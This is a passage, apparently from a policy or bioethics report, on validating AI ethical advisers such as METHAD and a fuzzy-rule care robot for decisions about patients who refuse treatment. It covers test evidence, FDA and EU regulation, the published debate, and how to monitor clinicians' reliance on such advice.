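Testing a model against one ethicist's labels can make it look worse or better than it is. Suppose the model's outputs differ from her labels by 0.25, using the formula above, and her labels differ from the average view of her profession by 0.15. If the model's and the ethicist's errors relative to that average are independent, their squares add up to 0.25². The model's distance from the profession is then √(0.25² − 0.15²) = 0.20, which is better than its test result. But if the ethicist also helped to build the model, as METHAD's did, the comparison can't reveal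 a bias that the two share, and the model may be worse than its test result.

One reply is that researchers can observe what a hospital ethics committee would advise, so they can validate a prediction of it like any other prediction. Meier and colleagues take this approach in aiming for METHAD to reproduce typical committee advice. The aim is legitimate, but evidence that a model predicts the committee's advice only supports claims about what the committee would advise. To decide from that prediction what should be done for a patient, the hospital also has to trust the committee. It may have good reasons to, such as the committee's training and the chance for the family to be heard. Those reasons depend on how the committee works, so they don't carry over to a program that copies its conclusions.

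The acceptable error is also harder to justify. In the bone example, the limit of 1,300 microstrains was calculated from how accurately the older model had sorted patients by fracture risk. The tolerances of 0.15 to 0.25 in Dyoub and Lisi's three referents don't come from any such calculation. Someone has to choose a tolerance and defend the choice, preferably before seeing the model's scores.

### Which regulations would cover an ethics adviser

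Neither of the FDA's credibility documents covers a machine ethics model that gives advice at the bedside. The 2023 guidance excludes such a model because it isn't built on first principles. The 2025 draft concerns AI that produces evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs, for use in regulatory decisions. The FDA still listed it as a draft in June 2026. A hospital can use the draft's method, but nothing requires a developer to follow it.

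The document most likely to matter is the FDA's guidance on software that advises clinicians, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. US law exempts such software from the rules for medical devices if it meets four conditions. None of the guidance's examples of exempt software gives ethical advice. The closest is a program that drafts treatment plans for people with cognitive impairment and takes their preferences into account. The table below therefore applies the conditions by analogy:

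| Condition for exemption | Care robot with the fuzzy rules | METHAD in an ethics committee |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images or signals | Probably fails, because the robot interprets movements and facial expressions | Meets it, because users type in the facts |
| Works with medical information about the patient or from accepted sources | Meets it in part | Probably meets it |
| Supports a health professional's judgment without replacing it | Fails, because the robot deals directly with the patient | Doubtful, because METHAD gives one verdict and some committee members may not be health professionals |
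| Lets the professional review the basis of the advice independently | Fails if the robot acts alone | Doubtful, because the advice depends on 54 learned weights |

The third condition is a particular problem for ethics software. Software that gives a single specific recommendation normally fails it. According to the law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the FDA will no longer enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. But people consult an ethics adviser because more than one option seems defensible, so a program that recommends one of them may not benefit from the change.

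Software that supports urgent decisions also falls outside the exemption, because the clinician has too little time to review the basis of its advice. FDA guidance notes that people rely too heavily on automated suggestions, especially under time pressure. A program that advises at night on whether to perform urgent surgery on a patient who is refusing it would therefore fail the fourth condition.

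This assumes that ethical advice counts as a medical purpose. A developer could argue that "respect her refusal" is advice about rights, not about treating a disease. The argument is weaker for "treat her despite her refusal". The guidance determines only whether the device rules apply, so an exempt program may not have been tested.

In the EU, the corresponding date is 2 August 2028. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. An ethics adviser would come under these duties only if it counted as a medical device and needed an assessment by an outside body.

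### One decision and two uses

A hospital could use a model in two ways to help decide whether to treat a patient despite her refusal. An ethics committee could use the output to prompt discussion before reaching its own decision. Or the model could recommend whether to override the refusal, and the team on duty would normally follow that recommendation.

The consequence is high in both cases because the question is the same, and a wrong answer could mean forcing treatment on someone entitled to refuse it or letting someone die who was too confused to make that decision. If the committee also hears from the patient, her relatives and her doctors, the model's influence is low, so the risk is medium, as with the vials. If the team follows the model, both its influence and the risk are high.

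If the committee's discussion ends in a decision about forced treatment, the first use is not low-risk, even if the developer chooses a milder question, such as "Which considerations should the committee discuss?" The hospital should also test the claim that the model has little influence, for example by having committee members record their opinions before and after seeing the output. If many of them change their opinions to match the output, the model's influence isn't low, even if the context of use describes it that way.

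For the second use, the hospital should first narrow the question. Medical ethics already settles cases in which a competent adult refuses treatment for herself, so the model has to get these right but adds little. It could be useful when the patient's capacity is in doubt, but the evidence on METHAD is limited for those cases.

The number of test cases should reflect the risk. Suppose the hospital wants 95% confidence that the model wrongly recommends overriding a competent refusal in fewer than 1% of such cases. Even if the model makes no mistakes, the hospital needs at least 299 independent test cases, because 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> is below 0.05. METHAD's test included 11 refusals. Correct answers on all 11 would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 24%, since 0.76<sup>11</sup> is about 0.05.

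Applied to both models, the assessment looks like this:

| Model and use | Model risk | Evidence needed | Evidence published | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METHAD, to prompt discussion | Medium | New cases labelled by outside ethicists; a comparison of committees with and without the model | Agreement on 69 cases, with results by case type; labels from case collections or the team's own ethicists | No outside panel and no test with a committee |
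| METHAD, to recommend whether to override | High | All of the above; about 300 competent refusals without an error; many cases of doubtful capacity; proof that different users enter the same case alike | The same 69 cases, including 11 refusals and 3 on mental health | Far too few cases, and no test with different users |
| Fuzzy model, to prompt discussion | Medium | Referents written by identified stakeholders; structural checks of the current rules; a comparison of committees | Structural checks of the original rules; scores against three illustrative referents | Unknown authors of the referents, unchecked revisions and no test with a committee |
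| Fuzzy model, to recommend whether to override | High | A model that can express the decision | Rules for accepting a refusal, trying later or trying now | Forced treatment isn't among its options, so the model doesn't fit the use |

A reviewer can reject the use in the last row by reading the list of actions, without any statistics, and should do so before anyone spends money on testing. Treating "try again now" as "override" would turn advice to talk to a patient into advice to force treatment on her.

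If a model is meant to prompt discussion, its agreement with ethicists is only part of what matters. It can remind the committee of an overlooked advance directive even when its verdict is wrong, or end the discussion too early with a correct verdict. The FDA draft recommends that developers test a model together with the person who works with it. The hospital could give comparable written cases to committees with and without the model, then have outside ethicists judge the committees' reasoning without knowing which ones used it. The fuzzy model would probably be poor at prompting discussion because it considers so few facts.

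Under the FDA draft, a developer whose evidence is insufficient can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test more rigorously, collect more data, add safeguards, change the model, or give up the proposed use. For METHAD, adding other evidence would turn the second use into the first, in which the committee decides and the model only contributes. This works only if the committee has time to meet. If a doctor has to decide alone overnight and has only the model's recommendation to go on, the doctor's approval adds no evidence.

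The published evidence does not justify using either model to recommend whether to override a refusal. A supervised trial could reasonably test METHAD as a discussion prompt, with mental health cases excluded. The fuzzy model needs verified rules and real referents before a trial would be informative.

### What a reviewer should ask for

The gaps in these two cases suggest seven requirements for any ethical decision model.

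1. A stated use. The file names the decision, the users, the patients and the other information available to them. It also lists the cases for which nobody should use the model.
2. Independent referents. People outside the project supply the verdicts or rules, and the file gives their professions, how the developer chose them and how often they disagree with one another.
3. Results by case type. The file reports wrongful interventions and wrongful omissions separately for each type, along with the number of cases. Refusals by competent patients always have their own row.
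4. Uncertainty. Every rate has a confidence interval. The developer also varies the inputs over the range that different clinicians might enter for the same patient. If METHAD's output ran from 0.42 to 0.63 over that range, for example, the recommendation would depend on who filled in the form, and the program should show the range instead of a verdict.
5. Robustness. The file reports repeat agreement, the flip rate and sensitivity to relevant facts.
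6. Re-verification after changes. Any new rule, weight, certainty factor or system prompt triggers the earlier checks again, with new test cases if the developer used the old ones for tuning. For a language model, the contract should also oblige the supplier to announce updates and keep the tested version available.
7. Monitoring. The hospital records how often staff follow the advice, and it regularly sends a sample of recent cases to outside ethicists. It sets in advance the result that would suspend the model. A change in the law or in professional standards also calls for a new test, because the right answer may have changed even though the model has not.

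Monitoring will be slow in a single hospital. Suppose a model agreed with outside ethicists in 90% of cases when the hospital approved it, and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in agreement to 80%. With a one-sided test at the usual 5% level, the hospital needs about 69 newly labelled cases. An ethics committee that sees 20 cases a year would take more than three years to collect them, so several hospitals would have to pool their cases to detect the decline in time.

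## Why a formally correct model may be unacceptable in the clinic

A program can meet its specification, match its referent and still recommend something that a good nurse would refuse to do. The smart home's failure to evacuate came from its rules, and one well-chosen scenario exposed the fault. In a hospital, problems can also come from facts the model cannot represent, inputs that depend on staff judgment, conflicts with the law, or the way people reach the decision. Formal checking helps only with the legal conflicts, and only after someone has written the law down as a requirement.

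### Where the gap opens

Suppose a man with failing kidneys refuses dialysis because the clinic is two hours away and nobody else can look after his wife. METHAD's questions cover his capacity, his willingness to take risks and what he stands to gain or lose, but not his reasons. He is a competent adult, so METHAD should recommend against dialysis, and ethicists given only the same inputs would probably agree. Yet a social worker who arranged transport and a carer for his wife might discover that he wants the treatment after all. A model checker can't find this fault because the model contains no information about his wife.

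Meier and colleagues call this danger *omitted-variable bias*. They explain that if METHAD had no input for a loss in quality of life, it would learn to recommend any treatment that the patient consents to and that extends life enough, even by a year of excruciating pain. They expect that only larger clinical trials will show whether METHAD needs more inputs. They stopped at twenty because a form that overburdens its users loses much of the advantage of using a computer.

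Other inputs look like facts but contain part of the moral judgment that the model is supposed to supply. For example, a woman who has been paralysed for twenty years arrives unconscious with pneumonia. She left no directive, and nobody knows her wishes. METHAD is then meant to rely entirely on the values entered for benefit and harm, which include her quality of life. Meier and colleagues note that outsiders frequently underestimate how good life with a disability is for the person living it. A doctor who makes this mistake may enter values that make saving her look less worthwhile, and she can't correct him. The result can then understate the benefit of saving her even if the calculation contains no errors.

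Assessing a patient's capacity raises the same problem. Doctors normally declare a patient either capable or incapable of deciding, and METHAD adds two levels in between as an experiment. Under both schemes, someone has to decide how much understanding is enough. A hospital that requires more understanding will override more refusals than one that requires less, even if both use the same software.

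Rules can also conflict with the law. Meier and colleagues describe a competent patient's informed refusal as a right enshrined in law, which raises the question of whether a model driven by the risk of harm can respect it. Dyoub and Lisi's original rules turn severity *s* and mental condition *m* into a risk *r*(*s*, *m*), and then turn the risk into an action *g*(*r*). Suppose, generously, that a good mental condition means the patient is competent. Respecting the right to refuse then requires:

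*g*(*r*(*s*, good)) = accept, for every *s*

The rules violate a competent patient's right to refuse when severity is high, because the robot then tries again later. Adjusting the certainty factors wouldn't help, because no rule leads from high severity to acceptance. A designer could make *r* ignore severity for competent patients, but *r* would then no longer measure risk. A cleaner repair is to check first whether the patient is competent, informed and free from pressure. If so, the robot accepts the refusal, and otherwise it calculates the risk. A risk-based model can respect the right to refuse only if a separate check like this one determines when risk is irrelevant.

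A defender of the original rules could reply that the robot never forces anyone to take medicine, and that a professional may even owe a patient a second conversation to make sure he has understood. This is a fair defence of one more visit, but it doesn't justify treating every refusal by a severely ill patient as provisional, since he could then never settle the matter. Some ethicists defend a sliding scale for judging competence, on which a more dangerous refusal calls for stronger evidence of understanding. Even on that view, the patient's refusal stands once he meets the standard.

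The law also varies from place to place. Some jurisdictions let minors consent to certain treatments, and Meier and colleagues say that anyone using METHAD there would have to remove its question about the age of majority. A model thoroughly validated in one country may therefore give unlawful advice in another.

The last gap concerns the fairness of the process. Suppose a daughter speaks for her mother, who has severe dementia and left no directive. METHAD is meant to weigh the daughter's recommendation by how well she knows her mother's wishes. If a doctor who has met her once gives her a low rating, her view counts for less, and she may never learn that anyone rated her. Even if METHAD's recommendation matches what an ethics committee would have advised, she can reasonably object that nobody heard her first. According to research that Meier and colleagues cite, people consider a fair process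 as important as a fair outcome, whether or not they agree with the result.

### Reasons for and against

Most of the published debate consists of argument. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* (Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 24 articles and 20 commentaries from a search of four databases in September 2022. Only one of the 44 publications was based on empirical research. It was presumably Howard, Rivlin and Candilis's study of surrogates, the people who decide for incapacitated patients. Its title sums up the surrogates' view of preference predictors as "good idea, but I should decide how they are used".

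The publications discussed five tools, of which only METHAD had been built. The other four were proposals. The Patient Preference Predictor would use data on other people's preferences to estimate which treatment an incapacitated patient would want. An "autonomy algorithm" would make similar estimates from health records and social media, and another algorithm would predict whether a patient would want resuscitation in an emergency. The last would assess the risks of major surgery, with the aim of reducing bias in who gets it.

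Most of the publications discussed either the Patient Preference Predictor or METHAD. Only METHAD is an ethical decision model, so much of the debate has little relevance to a patient who is awake and refusing treatment.

Benzinger and colleagues sorted the reasons by ethical principle. These were the main ones:

| Principle | Reasons for | Reasons against |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Better predictions would give more incapacitated patients the treatment they want; surrogates often guess wrong | Statistics about similar people replace the patient's own values; preferences are too unstable to predict well |
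| Beneficence | Reliable information for clinicians and families; support in small hospitals and primary care | Even a good algorithm can be wrong about an individual; programs lack empathy and miss context |
| Non-maleficence | Less stress for surrogates who face decisions unprepared | More stress when the program disagrees with them; clinicians lose ethical sensitivity |
| Justice | Less bias in selecting patients | Training data carry old biases forward; hospitals could adjust predictions to suit their budgets |

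Some of these reasons are conflicting predictions. For example, supporters expect surrogates to feel less stress and critics expect them to feel more, which a study of surrogates could test. Benzinger and colleagues did not grade the strength of the arguments, because ethicists have no agreed method for doing so. The range of views was also limited, with 42 of the 44 first authors based in the United States or Europe.

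Few of the publications discussed whether a program can explain its advice, and almost none discussed how people and programs work together, though both topics are prominent in the debate over ordinary clinical decision software. The second omission is serious for anyone judging whether a model is clinically acceptable.

Benzinger and colleagues also note that a program is hard to compare with a human ethics consultation, because specialists still disagree about which outcomes show that a consultation was good.

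### The dispute over METHAD

Several commentaries on METHAD appeared in the *American Journal of Bioethics* in 2022. In their original article, Meier and colleagues had anticipated some of the objections.

One objection is that METHAD can at best equal a committee of ethicists, because it learns only from ethicists' verdicts. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, compare it with programs that detect lung cancer. Those programs can outperform radiologists because their training data include early scans in which radiologists missed a cancer that later tests confirmed. METHAD has no later test to correct the ethicists' verdicts.

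Demaree-Cotton and colleagues also consider the training cases rather obvious, and doubt that what METHAD learns from them will carry over to hard ones, such as whether to put a child through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable quality of life. They suggest that training on the verdicts of many committees could average out the failings of any one of them. This would reduce random errors but preserve any mistake that most committees share.

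A second objection concerns justice. *Automating Justice* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) argues that any such algorithm is unethical if it leaves out justice, because social and economic conditions are closely connected with the other facts of a case. Meier and colleagues omitted only the fair distribution of resources, and they accept that procedural justice, the fairness of the process, applies to METHAD. In their view, procedural justice requires that everyone involved can retrace the decision (transparency) and that users can change the inputs and ideally the model (control). They chose a network with readable nodes partly for this reason. They concede that METHAD will still be more opaque than a good discussion among ethicists, and that people must be able to override its decisions or appeal against them.

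Rahimzadeh and colleagues think that fairer procedures are among the best reasons to develop such software. They work on a system that helps committees decide which researchers may use genetic data. Every applicant fills in the same form, and the committee compares the request with machine-readable terms taken from the participants' consent. An applicant can predict why a committee might refuse, and can appeal. This is a fair procedure, but it depends on someone having written down the terms of consent beforehand. At the bedside, people often disagree about what the patient agreed to or would agree to now.

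They would also train such systems on the values of the patients, families and communities affected, which would address the complaint that METHAD's labels reflect only ethicists' views. The developers would then have to decide what to do when a family and a patient disagree, as Dyoub and Lisi had to decide what to do when their three referents disagreed.

Other critics doubt that METHAD solves a real problem. In a commentary printed just before *Automating Justice*, Aurelia Sauerbrei and her co-authors call it a "classic example of technical sweetness", meaning that the appeal of the technical challenge came before any reflection on what the tool was for. Meier and colleagues do suggest that METHAD could help train medical students and future ethicists, or give patients and relatives informal guidance in cases that would never reach a committee. They do not intend it to be used unsupervised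 in the foreseeable future, but think that programs may one day replace human judgment in some settings, such as emergencies with more moral decisions than people can handle. Rahimzadeh and colleagues reject this prospect even for emergencies.

Teaching is a plausible use, because a student can learn from arguing with a wrong answer. Informal guidance is harder to defend, because a family that never reaches a committee has nobody to notice when the program is wrong.

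### Responsibility and moral skill

Clinicians are accountable for what they do on a program's advice. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* presents two problems. If the program is effectively a black box, staff can't explain or justify a treatment decision to the patient, to colleagues or to those who oversee them. The program's advice would also need so much authority to do its intended job that staff could not block a morally bad recommendation.

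The first problem affects METHAD less than it affects a language model, because METHAD's nodes have names and its weights are visible. But a doctor couldn't give a patient "autonomy had a value of 0.77" as a reason. She would still have to explain why autonomy should count that much in this case.

The second problem depends on what kind of authority the program's advice has. Staff can't act as a safeguard if they have to obey the advice, but they gain little from it if they can ignore it without thinking. A hospital could require them to consider the advice and record their reasons for following or rejecting it, so that they remain responsible for the decision. This takes time, though, and a hospital that bought the program to save time might not give them that time. The issue extends beyond ethics software. In a letter, Ruiz-Hidalgo, Pujol Farriols and Elosua Llanos (2026) call it a more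 fundamental challenge than whether AI will replace physicians, since algorithms increasingly generate, structure or constrain clinical decisions.

Relying on a program could also weaken the skills staff need to supervise it. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *Ethical Algorithmic Advice*, warn that algorithmic advice would probably limit the ethical sensitivity clinicians develop by working through difficult cases. Mark Coeckelbergh, in a chapter of van Rysewyk and Pontier's book, similarly argues that good care depends on practical know-how, so anyone judging a new machine should ask whether it leads caregivers to work less carefully.

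In the same book, Julia Inthorn and her co-authors are more hopeful. They propose "serious games", in which doctors learn about ethical decisions by experience, with support from a machine. Much of the difference between the two views may come from whether the doctor decides before or after seeing the program's answer. A doctor who decides first and then compares answers still gets the practice, while one who reads the program's answer first may get very little. A hospital could test this by giving two groups of trainees the same cases, one group in each order, then having both groups decide new cases without the program.

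### The case in favour

Defenders' best argument is that these programs could provide ethics support where there is none. Many hospitals have no ethicist on duty at night, and some have none at all. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues accept that a program that only imitates a committee could improve decisions when no committee can meet. Benzinger and colleagues found others making the same argument for small hospitals and primary care. In an article on how AI could change clinical ethics, the bioethicist Craig Klugman expects software to replace ethicists sooner at smaller hospitals without full-time ethicists. Even imperfect advice might help a hospital with no ethics support, but a hospital that dismissed a part-time ethicist to buy the program could end up worse off.

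Consistency is another advantage. Two committees may treat similar patients differently, and one committee may be more careful in the morning than at the end of a long day. A fixed program with no random element gives the same answer to the same inputs. Enck, interviewed in Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics*, argues that patients and ethicists should even want programs as decision aids. The article adds that developers can program such tools to avoid systematic biases and errors. That is possible in principle, but METHAD's early errors on refusals were systematic. Even a consistent program may also give different answers if two doctors describe the same patient differently.

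The third advantage is that a program makes reasons explicit, which can help even when its recommendation is wrong. People often have strong moral intuitions without knowing what produced them. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues imagine a committee that rejects a program's recommendation because it thinks beneficence deserves more weight than the program gave it. The committee then has to identify and defend its disagreement, and the patient gets a better explanation. In disputed cases, the program could also show which weights favour continuing treatment and which favour stopping, without choosing between them. METHAD gives only a single score, but its developers could add such a display.

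### What clinicians do with a program's advice

According to Benzinger and colleagues, METHAD had been used only in hypothetical settings by the time of their review, and MedEthEx never got past the testing stage. Neither model had therefore produced evidence of how staff treat a program's ethical advice about real patients. A randomised trial of death predictions, a different kind of advice, gives some indication.

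In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death in advanced cancer* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022), 283 palliative care professionals, nearly all in the UK, read five summaries based on real patients. They estimated each patient's chance of surviving two weeks, received another estimate as advice, and then gave a final estimate. The researchers told one group that the advice came from a prognostic algorithm. In the other group, they told doctors that it came from a nurse and everyone else that it came from a doctor. The algorithm had produced all the advice, so both groups received the same estimates.

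The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The average weight was 0.44 for advice labelled as the algorithm's and 0.31 for advice labelled as a clinician's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.18 for the difference. At these weights, someone who first said 60% and was then advised 80% would move to about 69% in the algorithm group and 66% in the other. Doctors gave less weight to advice than nurses did, but both gave more to advice labelled as the algorithm's. The researchers found no evidence that this difference depended on years of experience.

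The label may not explain the whole difference. The algorithm group also read that an earlier study had found the tool as accurate as a doctor's or nurse's prediction, and Bruun and colleagues don't mention a similar reassurance for the other group. On average, participants still stayed closer to their own first estimate than to the advice. Prognosis also has a right answer that becomes known within two weeks. On a moral question, clinicians might trust a program less, because they may feel that a person should decide, or more, because they feel less sure of themselves.

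Klugman expects clinicians to do the opposite when ethical advice is unwelcome. In *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions*, he says that it is probably easier to ignore an algorithm than a person who has written a note in the patient's chart. The article adds that clinicians often dislike an ethicist's answer, and that ethicists have reason to worry about clinicians using AI to avoid a consultation. His prediction comes from experience and the trial was an experiment on another subject, but the two are compatible. Clinicians might rely on a program only when it supports them, which would make them more confident without improving their decisions.

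### Why uptake is not enough

The trial shows why frequent use is poor evidence that a model deserves to be used. The advice was equally good in both groups, so its quality can't explain why one group gave it more weight. On a ward, staff may follow a program's advice, whether or not it is right for the patient, because the hospital expects them to or because they think following it will protect them if someone complains.

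A high rate of use can be misleading, as an invented example shows. A hospital uses a model in 200 cases, and staff record their own decision before they see the model's advice. The two agree in 160 cases. In the other 40, staff switch to the model's answer 30 times, so they follow it in 190 cases, or 95%. Outside ethicists then review the 30 switches without knowing which answer came from the model. They prefer the model's answer in 15 and the staff's original decision in the other 15, so on balance the switches improved nothing. If the hospital had recorded only the final decisions, it would have seen the 95% but not the lack of improvement.

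Resistance can be equally uninformative, since staff may reject a sound model because nobody consulted them. In another chapter of van Rysewyk and Pontier's book, Blay Whitby draws on experience in aviation to argue that professionals' resistance is manageable only if they are fully involved in changes to procedures at every stage. Involvement can also improve the model, since nurses may know which facts are missing from the form. But it can't replace evidence about the quality of the model's advice, because a team can become attached to a poor model that it helped to design.

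### Measuring acceptability

A hospital could begin by running the program on each case that comes before its ethics committee, without showing the output to anyone involved in the decision. Two members of staff would separately enter the facts of each case. After the committee had decided, researchers would compare its advice with both outputs and list any fact that the committee treated as decisive but the program had no input for. This would test two of the gaps. Differences between the two sets of inputs would show how much depends on who judges capacity or quality of life, and the list would show what the model can't represent. If the program has no input for a decisive fact in one case out of ten, 30 independent cases have a 96% chance of including at least one such case (1 − 0.9³⁰).

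Silent running can't show how the program's output affects staff, because nobody sees it. The committee may also be wrong, so someone outside the hospital should review its disagreements with the program without knowing which side was which. Finally, the cases that reach a committee differ from those that don't, and the argument about access concerns the cases that don't, so researchers would need a sample from wards that rarely call an ethicist.

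Once staff do see the advice, the hospital should record every *override*, a decision that departs from the advice, along with the reason. A short list of reasons could follow the gaps described above:

- the program lacked a relevant fact;
- staff disputed an input, such as the level of capacity;
- the advice conflicted with the law or a professional duty;
- the patient or family objected to how the decision was being made;
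- staff weighed the principles differently.

If the form requires an explanation only for overrides, a tired doctor can avoid the paperwork by agreeing, so staff should also give reasons for a random sample of the decisions in which they followed the advice. They should record their own view before seeing the advice, as in the example of the 200 cases. A low override rate could still mean either good advice or inattentive staff. To find out which, researchers could add a few deliberately bad recommendations to written practice cases and count how many the staff reject, but they should not try this with real patients.

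Finally, researchers should ask patients and relatives whether they knew that a program was involved, whether they could correct what staff had entered about them, whether someone explained the decision in terms they understood, and whether they knew how to challenge it. The answers of people who disagreed with the outcome are especially useful, because people who got what they wanted have less reason to examine how the decision was made. For comparison, researchers should ask the same questions, except those about the program, of families whose cases went through an ordinary ethics consultation.

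These interviews will miss some of the people who matter most, including patients who lacked capacity or have died, and a relative may remember the process differently from how the patient experienced it. Satisfaction can also be misplaced. The daughter who didn't know that a doctor had given her a low rating might describe the process as fair, so the interviewer should show her what staff entered before asking whether it was.
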